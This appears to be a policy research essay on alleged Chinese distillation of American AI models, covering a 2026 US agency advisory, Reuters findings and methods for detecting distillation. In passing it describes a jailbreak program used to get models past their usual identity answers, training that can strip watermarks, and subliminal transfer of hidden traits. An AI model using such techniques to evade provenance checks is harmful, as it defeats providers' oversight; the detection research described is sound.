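The NSA, CISA and FBI gave far more detail in their joint advisory of 8 September 2026. They accused six companies and listed the American models and the skills that each had targeted.

| Company | Period | American models | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, 4o, "4 Mini", "4 Nano" and 5; Grok 4 | Legal work, writing, question answering, agentic functions, assistant roles |
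| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering, mathematics, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, creating images and characters |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 and Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Reasoning, software engineering |
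| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models; five GPT models from GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5.2 | Coding, agentic functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

Anthropic has published exchange counts for all of these companies except StepFun. The agencies also make claims about GPT, Gemini and Grok, which Anthropic's records could not cover. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

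The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' model development, rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company can put great effort into collecting answers and still gain little from them. Lambert's examples of stronger teachers that failed to improve a dataset show how that can happen.

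The agencies put the total for all six companies at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". Even 100 billion tokens would be 0.7% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The small share does not refute the agencies, because a small amount of well-chosen data can have a large effect. But to support the word "core", they would need evidence from inside the companies, such as test scores for the same model with and without the American data.

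DeepSeek's recent history suggests that a lack of suitable chips can hold a company back even when it has American models' answers to train on. Uren writes that DeepSeek's V4 model came out late because the company tried to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's.

The skills listed for DeepSeek are also surprising, given that R1 became famous for mathematics, programming and logic. The list omits mathematics, and it includes programming only if that is what the agencies mean by "functional creation optimization". Most of the other items concern writing, legal work and helpful conversation. The agencies do say more generally that DeepSeek targeted reasoning. But if the detailed list is accurate, much of the American data went into making DeepSeek's models better general assistants.

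The agencies object that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the price of distilled data. They are right in principle, but the missing amount may be modest. Epoch AI estimates that R1's fine-tuning set contained 6.4 billion tokens. At OpenAI's January 2025 price for o1, those tokens would have cost $384,000, about 7% of $5.6 million. DeepSeek would have paid more if it bought many answers and discarded most of them. Any such payment for V3 must also have come before December 2024, very early in the campaign the agencies describe.

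### Dates that do not fit

The agencies write that DeepSeek used the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025), before most of the listed models came out.

| Alleged teacher | Release | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
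| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, late August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI sold no models under those names. The agencies could mean GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

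The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 through several updates, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) tested one of them, R1-0528. This would explain why the list includes Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, but not why it includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025, well after the agencies' period ends. The agencies also describe R1 as a model "released in early 2025", which can only mean the original, so no single reading makes all of their dates correct.

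The MiniMax entry has a similar problem, because MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro, one of its alleged teachers, came out in November. In this case a later version, M2.1, would fit, since MiniMax released it in December and the agencies date the activity to late 2025.

These mistakes do not show that the accusations are false, since someone may have merged records from different periods. But they matter a great deal for the original R1, which convinced many people that a frontier system could be cheap. Of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini were available in time to be used in training R1, and none of them produces the long reasoning traces for which R1 is known. The list omits o1, the obvious candidate, although OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' reasoning. The advisory therefore helps very little in determining what R1 gained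 from American models.

### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 also fits the release dates, but narrowly. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, on 9 June 2026. Moonshot released a preview of K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, and Moonshot had almost certainly finished most of its pre-training before Fable 5 appeared. Unless Moonshot had access to Fable 5 before its release, it could have used the model's answers only late in post-training.

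Five weeks is enough time to collect a rival model's answers and train on them. To match the 800,000 examples in R1's fine-tuning set, Moonshot would have needed about 38,000 usable answers a day for three weeks, far fewer than the 640,000 exchanges a day in one of the Alibaba campaigns Anthropic described. At the speed of V3's pre-training, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have gone through the R1 set twice in just over an hour, and a model with ten times as many active parameters would need about half a day. Testing the result and running reinforcement learning on it would take much longer.

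It is unclear whether Moonshot did this. Lambert doubts that Fable had any effect on K3, and the only attempts to distill Fable that Anthropic has described were Zhipu's. The agencies may have seen traffic that reached Fable through a cloud provider or reseller and that Anthropic did not link to Moonshot, but they have not explained why their account differs from Anthropic's.

In a statement on K3 that CSET translated, China's Commerce Ministry argued that the short interval between American and Chinese releases is evidence against distillation. This is a good argument against the idea that K3 got most of its ability from Fable, but a much weaker one against the idea that Moonshot used Fable's answers to improve a nearly finished model, or trained it on output from Claude models of the year before.

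### What the agencies have published

The agencies have published the names of the companies and the models, a general description of how the requests traveled, and signs that providers can look for. They have not published account records, samples of the exchanges, training files from the Chinese companies, or an explanation of how they got their information. Readers have to trust them on the central claim that the companies trained particular models on the answers.

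The lists of teachers also raise doubts about how the agencies compiled them. Moonshot's includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model in August 2025. Anyone can train on its outputs without an account or proxy, so using it is hardly evidence of a covert campaign. The list also includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and counts Gemini 2.5 Flash Image twice, once under its nickname, "Nano Banana". Perhaps the list shows which models Moonshot's software could access rather than which ones Moonshot trained on.

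The entry for MiniMax also mixes distillation with ordinary use. The agencies write that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code for internal programming. This use may have broken Anthropic's rules and certainly helped the company, but it doesn't put Claude's answers into a model's training data.

Part of the advisory repeats what companies had already reported, so that part isn't independent confirmation. One example is MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model, which SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions. Other details are new. StepFun allegedly spread its requests over a pool of employees' accounts, and companies ran central systems that removed identifying information and chose the cheapest route to each model. One provider would have trouble seeing all of this in its own logs, so the agencies probably combined several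 providers' records or had information from inside the Chinese companies.

The agencies also write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld calls this an inference without direct evidence, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that being aware of the campaigns does not mean directing them. Awareness is a fairly modest claim in any case. Uren reports that the State Department had sent Beijing a formal diplomatic protest around the time of the April memo, so by then the Chinese government at least knew of the allegations.

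### Chinese papers, patents and job notices

Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents from Chinese organizations. In a report that The Straits Times carried in November 2026, they concluded that distilling rivals' models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the training material.

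The earliest example in the report dates from November 2024, two months before R1's release. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

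Compute-based monitoring has almost no chance of noticing a project like this. If each example had 5,000 tokens, which is an assumption, one pass through the data would take

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (10,750 × 5,000) ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

or about 400,000 times less than the EU's threshold of 10^25. At the speed assumed for the hypothetical data center earlier, this is eight hours of work for a single H100, although the model needs several chips to fit in memory.

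Later projects taught narrower skills. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then used it to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem, and trained a smaller model to do the planning.

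An earlier Reuters review, which Military Times published in July, examined more than 80 papers and patents with military or security links. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, analyzed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters verified the literature and added about two dozen cases. Researchers in a Chinese military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit wanted a model that could work with sensitive source code, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had GPT-3.5 summarize software code and used the summaries to train a domestic model that they could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a system that classifies social media posts.

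Nearly all the examples in the two reports involve smaller or specialized models, though Reuters gives no proportion. Such models can matter as much as a frontier system to a government worried about a particular military use. They need few chips, and their teacher models do not have to be the latest. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were cheap, and far from the frontier by 2025.

These documents are strong evidence that the practice is common. The researchers had no obvious reason to falsely claim they used American models, and many institutions independently report the same method. But Reuters looked for documents about distillation, so its 300 documents cannot show what share of Chinese AI projects use it. A job notice or a patent may also describe distillation from a company's own models, and a patent can cover a method nobody has used.

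It is much harder to infer from these papers whether a frontier model such as K3 was trained on a rival's outputs. University researchers name their teacher model because readers need to know how they made the data. Companies that build frontier models usually keep their post-training data secret, and they have even less reason to publish it if it includes a rival's outputs. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who used o1's answers trained their own copy of Qwen, which did not change the version Alibaba offers. The paper by Alibaba's researchers is more relevant, but it covers smaller models and a limited set of languages.

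People with direct knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and at least the official had an interest in which explanation was accepted.

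### Beijing's replies

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations each time. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander", Uren reports. On 9 September the Commerce Ministry answered the joint advisory in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

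The Commerce Ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies "extensively distill Chinese models". Thinking Machines, an American developer, is one good example. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that it pre-trained its Inkling model independently but used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning it. Sequoia Capital notes that this was legal because K2.5 is open, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models.

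The ministry also considers the geographic restrictions in American user agreements unfair, and says the US agencies are using state power to protect private companies' terms. So part of the dispute is whether Chinese companies should have to respect those terms at all. The ministry did not address the advisory's specific claims about disguised requests and pooled accounts.

Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. When US Commerce Department officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese regulators defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments. A US official gave this account to Reuters, and China's Cyberspace Administration did not respond to questions about it.

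Beijing's published policies leave the same question open. In January 2026, eight agencies issued an industrial policy that supports distillation for use in manufacturing, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged ways to reduce the computing that AI needs. None of the government documents that Reuters reviewed tells companies to distill American models. Chinese developers appear unsure of the limits. According to one person familiar with the discussions, they have recently asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organized collection of its answers.

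## Whether distillation can be detected in a finished model

Outsiders can't check most company records or intelligence findings, but they can examine many of the disputed models, including open-weight ones such as DeepSeek-R1, for signs of a teacher model. The best tests work very well on small models with a known history, but their results for R1 are ambiguous.

Even if a test is clearly positive, the developer may have collected the other model's text unintentionally, and text collected on purpose may have added little to the model's abilities. An investigator therefore has to establish separately whether the training data contained a teacher's text, whether the developer put it there deliberately, and how much capability it added.

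### Models that call themselves ChatGPT or Claude

Some models introduce themselves as another company's assistant. This may be a sign of distillation, because a model trained on ChatGPT's answers could easily learn to use its name. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by asking eight models who had developed them. They started from 50 prompts and used a jailbreak program to find wordings that got past the models' usual answers, and GPT-4o mini judged the replies. DeepSeek-V3 identified itself as another known model in 25% of attempts and R1 did so in 29%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did.

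When the researchers checked samples of these verdicts by hand, they agreed with at least 96% of the positive ones, so the counts are fairly reliable. The cause of the misidentifications is much less certain. The web contains a lot of chatbot output, and a model can learn another model's name from it during pre-training. Before fine-tuning, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B misidentified itself in 29% of attempts, as often as R1, and Meta is not among the companies the US agencies accused. Some jailbreak prompts also suggest a false identity. When Lee and colleagues counted only replies to prompts without identity-related words, the rates fell to 7% for V3 and 5% for R1.

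Fine-tuning can also remove the evidence. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B misidentified itself in 21% of attempts before fine-tuning and in none afterwards. Microsoft relied heavily on GPT's outputs to train Phi-4, yet most of the model's answers named Microsoft as its developer, alone or with OpenAI. Its developers had probably prepared the data on this subject carefully.

Accidental exposure is a less convincing explanation for the results from Qwen-Max, a closed Alibaba model. About 32% of its false identifications involved Claude, whereas Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models mostly named GPT, and Claude's answers are probably much rarer on the web than ChatGPT's. But Alibaba could have taken Claude's answers from a public dataset, without sending Claude any requests.

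### DeepSeek's statement to Nature's referees

DeepSeek itself has said that V3's base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, through their answers on the web. It described the training data in the supplement to its peer-reviewed Nature paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025; supplement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*). DeepSeek said it pre-trained the base model only on web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". It said it did not intentionally add OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pre-training.

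DeepSeek also told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. This contradicts OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek trained on its models' reasoning. DeepSeek's training data or OpenAI's usage records could settle the matter, but neither company has published them.

Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, told Scientific American he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. He thought other labs' attempts to repeat the work showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them. Those attempts are evidence that DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's reasoning traces, but they don't establish whether it used them.

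DeepSeek's statements concern pre-training and copied reasoning examples, and do not rule out other uses of a rival's model, such as grading answers or supplying ordinary assistant replies. DeepSeek reused V3's fine-tuning data to train R1 on tasks other than reasoning, and Stanford CRFM finds that the company has not fully disclosed how it acquired the data for turning V3 into R1. Much of the US agencies' list of the skills DeepSeek targeted, such as writing and legal work, could therefore be accurate even if DeepSeek never trained R1 on OpenAI reasoning traces.

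### Similar style and similar answers

Researchers can also compare how two models write. Lee and colleagues gave twelve models the same questions, including 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. An AI judge rated each answer's similarity to GPT-4o's from 1 to 5. An earlier version of GPT-4o averaged 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63.

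This ranking seems to support the suspicions about Alibaba and DeepSeek, but the method does badly on models whose teacher is publicly known. On the mathematics problems, the six small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored only 3.2 to 3.8 for similarity to R1. Claude scored 4.1 for similarity to GPT-4o, even though Lee and colleagues consider Claude one of the least distilled models. R1 scored 4.68 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, higher than the full version of o1, which scored 4.50. Strong models probably write similar solutions to the same problem whether or not one learned from the other.

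Classifiers trained to recognize each model's style have a related weakness, which is that they may match a new model to whichever familiar one it resembles most. Copyleaks, which sells text-screening software, used three such classifiers and found that 74.2% of DeepSeek's text matched OpenAI's style, according to Tech.co's *Study*. The company had studied texts from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. If a classifier is trained only on these four families, its error rate on them doesn't show how often it would wrongly link a fifth to one of them. Measuring that would require testing it on many models that weren't trained on OpenAI's text, and such models are now hard to find.

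### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to its model's text instead of relying on the model's natural style. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine how the vocabulary is split in half at each step, and the model slightly favors tokens from one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the favored tokens and check whether they make up more than half the text.

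A student trained on watermarked text learns to favor the same tokens in the same contexts. In 2024, Sander and colleagues called this effect "radioactive". Diao and colleagues report that it was detectable in the student even when only a small fraction of the training data carried the watermark.

The pattern can be very faint if the auditor has enough text. If n is the number of tokens and g the number of favored ones, the excess in standard deviations is

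z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

Suppose a student picks favored tokens 52% of the time. In 1,000 tokens, z is about 1.3, which would happen by chance about one time in ten. In 10,000 tokens, z is 4, which would happen by chance about one time in 30,000. This calculation assumes the tokens are independent, so an auditor has to exclude repeated phrases.

Watermarks are less reliable against a developer who expects them. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Pan and colleagues that training a student can often weaken or remove watermarks. A more recent scheme, Antidistillation Fingerprinting (2026), adjusts the teacher's word choices to leave a signal in the student. Diao and colleagues point out that most watermarks change the model's output for every customer.

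A watermark can reveal distillation only if the provider was already using it when the developer collected the answers. If the provider keeps the key secret, outsiders have to trust its test results. A customer may also post watermarked answers online, where a developer's web crawler picks them up. The watermark would then correctly show that the provider's text was in the training data, although the developer never requested that text from the provider's model.

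### Traits that pass between related models

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a teacher model favor owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to favor owls, although the data never mentioned them. A provider might hope to plant a similar harmless preference in its own model and look for it in a rival's.

The method is of little use between companies, because it generally requires the teacher and the student to start from the same base model. If both models started with the same parameters, training on the teacher's text also moves the student toward the teacher in ways unrelated to that text. A student with different starting parameters generally would not pick up a preference for owls from the teacher's numbers. OpenAI and DeepSeek pre-train their own base models, so a preference planted in GPT would probably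 not reach DeepSeek's models this way. The method could still help when two developers build on the same open-weight model.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat and colleagues found a better way to identify a teacher model. They compare the suspect model with an earlier version of itself and measure which candidate teacher's text it now predicts better. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the project.

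For each piece of a candidate's text, the researchers calculate the average loss per token. A lower loss means that a model finds the text more probable. The score is the earlier version's loss minus the later version's. In this invented example, A is the real teacher:

| Candidate teacher | Earlier version's loss | Later version's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

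Between the earlier and later versions, the model's loss on A's text fell twice as much as its loss on B's. An auditor who looked only at the later version would choose B, because the loss on B's text is lower, and would miss that B's text was already easier to predict in the earlier version.

The researchers trained 24 small student models, each on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers, and kept the 19 that improved. Their method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. It also identified R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of seven released models that DeepSeek or other researchers had openly trained on R1's outputs.

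Identification gets harder when the real teacher may not be among the candidates. The researchers set a minimum lead that the top candidate must have over the runner-up. The minimum that worked best for the small students gave the right answer in 85.5% of their cases but only 53.6% of the cases with released models. Recalibrating on other students of R1 raised accuracy on the released models to 92.9%. In the controlled experiments, accuracy was only 60.5% when the calibration data included no students of the teacher in question. An auditor would therefore want confirmed students of Claude to calibrate on before testing a suspected one.

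Hidden reasoning is an even bigger problem. When the researchers scored R1's final answers without its reasoning traces, they did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven released models. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning, so an independent auditor would lack the most useful text. The companies could run the test on the full traces themselves, but outsiders would again depend on a competitor's private evidence.

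Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models with a disputed history, and describe these results as preliminary.

| Model tested | Earlier model used for comparison | Top-ranked candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, near the top |
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview |

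The QwQ result is the most credible because the two versions are only about four months apart and DeepSeek released R1 between them. R1 is open-weight, so Alibaba would have needed no covert access to it. The GPT-OSS result is less credible because there is no suitable earlier version for comparison. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL is so old that almost any modern text would look like an improvement, and the method ranks a Chinese model as the most likely teacher of an American one.

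The comparison for R1 is also weak, because DeepSeek-MoE-16B is a much smaller and older model, and DeepSeek changed a great deal between the two, including the web data it trained on. In a separate test based on o1's habit of using unusual characters, the researchers measured how much worse a model predicts o1's text when ordinary codes replace those characters. The difference was 0.057 to 0.073 for four models they had trained on o1's answers and at most 0.037 for nine models with no expected link to o1. For R1 it was 0.937, about thirteen times the highest of those four. A difference that large suggests that the comparison measures more than distillation, perhaps because the older DeepSeek model handles such characters poorly.

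### A test with a known false-alarm rate

Regulators and courts would want to know how often a test accuses an innocent developer. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, address this by training "shadow" models with a known history. They fine-tuned 50 copies of a small Llama model on a Qwen teacher's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers from a dataset. They then measured how well each copy, and the suspect, predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions. If M is the number of independent copies and k of them match the teacher at least as well as the suspect does, the p-value is

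p = (k + 1) / (M + 1)

With 50 independent copies, the lowest possible value is 1/51, or about 2%. The test correctly classified every suspect as distilled or independent. Combining the questions was essential because a single question barely separated the two groups. The test still flagged students trained on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning, though by a smaller margin.

A p-value of 0.1% would take at least 999 independent copies, each trained in roughly the same way as the suspect. This would be expensive for a frontier model, and outsiders rarely know the suspect's training procedure. Chen and Du also assume that the auditor has questions the suspect trained on, probably from the provider's logs.

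None of the independent copies in the comparison group learned from another teacher's reasoning. A developer that trained on its own model's traces, or on R1's, might therefore look guilty because its model writes long explanations. The 2% rate applies only to innocent models trained like those in the experiment.

A narrower test is meant to identify the questions a student trained on. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a student's answers to 20 questions from its training set with its answers to 20 others. The student more often gave nearly all the probability to a single token when answering questions it had trained on. This could help a provider that has a list of unusual questions from suspected accounts, although a model may also be very certain when a question is easy.

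### Presence, intent and capability

DeepSeek has already conceded that V3's pre-training data contained text from OpenAI's models. Another test that finds traces of those models in R1 would add little unless it could also rule out the web as the source.

Evidence of intent requires material that a developer is unlikely to have found by accident. Suppose a provider's logs contain 10,000 questions that nobody published, all from accounts linked to one company. If that company's model shows signs of having trained on those questions but not on similar ones, accidental exposure is very unlikely. The company could still have bought the transcripts from a reseller, which would be deliberate but involve no direct requests to the provider.

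None of these tests measures how much capability a student gained from distillation, and a very confident detection can accompany a negligible gain. Rawat and colleagues could identify the right teacher after training a student on only 32 examples, far too few to teach it much. They also correctly identified GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher of a small Llama model that had gained little from the training.

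DeepSeek's benchmark scores better indicate how much R1 could have gained from outside examples. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero, which trained on no worked solutions after pre-training, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems during reinforcement learning. The finished R1 scored 79.8%. If DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is accurate, any reasoning examples it added later could not have been essential to R1's mathematical ability. On Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, the score rose much more, from 53.6 for R1-Zero to 92.3 for R1. Outside data could have contributed far more to that gain, though DeepSeek's own data and further reinforcement learning could also explain it.

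The benefit from pre-training is harder to estimate. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* notes that V3 may have made good guesses at the start of reinforcement learning partly because its pre-training data included other models' answers found online. Measuring the effect would require pre-training V3 again without those answers.

### Models that nobody outside can test

The tests available to an investigator depend on how much access the developer gives.

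| What outsiders can get | Tests they can run |
|---|---|
| Weights of the model and a recent earlier version | Comparison of the two versions, and all the tests below |
| Weights of the finished model only | Tests that use token probabilities, with a less suitable model for comparison |
| Text answers from an app or API | Identity and similarity tests, and watermark tests for whoever has the key |
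| Nothing | None |

A company may also keep its strongest model for internal use and release a smaller one trained on that model's answers. If the internal model had learned from Claude, the released model would inherit some of Claude's abilities through text that Claude never wrote. Rawat and colleagues do not know which model their method would identify if one teacher wrote the data and another rewrote it. An outsider's list of possible teachers would not include the internal model.

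If a state never releases the student model, outsiders cannot examine it. Outsiders know about the Chinese military model that learned from GPT-3.5's code summaries only because its developers published their work. With a secret project, foreign analysts would have no answers, token probabilities or benchmark scores to compare. They might still estimate the project's computing power, but they could not tell from the model whether it had a teacher, or notice that it performed better than its training compute would suggest. Any evidence of distillation would have to come from the teacher's provider, intercepted communications or someone inside the project.

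## What the measured gap between US and Chinese models can show

If Chinese developers gained a lot from training on American models' answers, their models should perform better than their computing power predicts, and on the published figures they do. But better algorithms, undeclared chips and training aimed at the tests would also raise scores. Evaluators also disagree about how close the Chinese models are to American ones.

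### The size of the gap

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American technology policy group, accompanies the group's October 2026 report. It compares the best US and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score.

| Date or models compared | US lead in ECI points |
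|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 |
| January 2025 | About 3 |
| November 2025 | About 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 (163) and Kimi K3 (158) | 5 |

SCSP read the 2023 and 2025 values off a chart, so they are approximate. Epoch AI's own table implies a US lead of about 8 points in November 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5 and Alibaba's best Qwen3 model at 145.8. The two smallest gaps follow major Chinese releases, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The gap tends to look small after such a release because the next American model is not out yet.

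The measured gap does not rise and fall with the alleged distillation. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax all distilled American models at some point in 2025, yet the US lead roughly tripled that year. The lead might have grown even more without distillation, but we cannot determine that from the index.

A small gap in points also doesn't mean two models are equally useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work in January 2025, when the gap was smallest. By August 2026, they thought Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

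Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points; its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. The split between open and closed models does not exactly match the one between Chinese and US models, since OpenAI has released open models and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. But the strongest open models in the May table are Chinese.

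yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, explains how to calculate a lag in months. If an open model comes out on date D with a certain score, and the first closed model to reach that score came out on date T, the lag is D − T. It describes how long ago the leaders passed the follower's level, and it can be short even when the leaders are now far ahead. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

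Other evaluators got different lags for the same model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 only on cybersecurity.

| Measure | American model at a similar level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
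| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, long cyber exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

The trend is also uncertain. The 4 to 7 month lag that UK AISI measured is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it found for open models from January to September 2025. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index.

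### The US government's tests

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

CAISI treats AI models like students taking an exam. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success is

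p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability into a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 therefore means about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400)). On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 7% of the time. The models' percentage scores on whole tests are closer together because tests mix easy and hard tasks.

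| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, mostly private) | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |
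| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI's overall score gives equal weight to five domains, so the one test of abstract reasoning counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. V4 came close to the American models in mathematics but did much worse in abstract reasoning. An index with more weight on mathematics would show a smaller gap.

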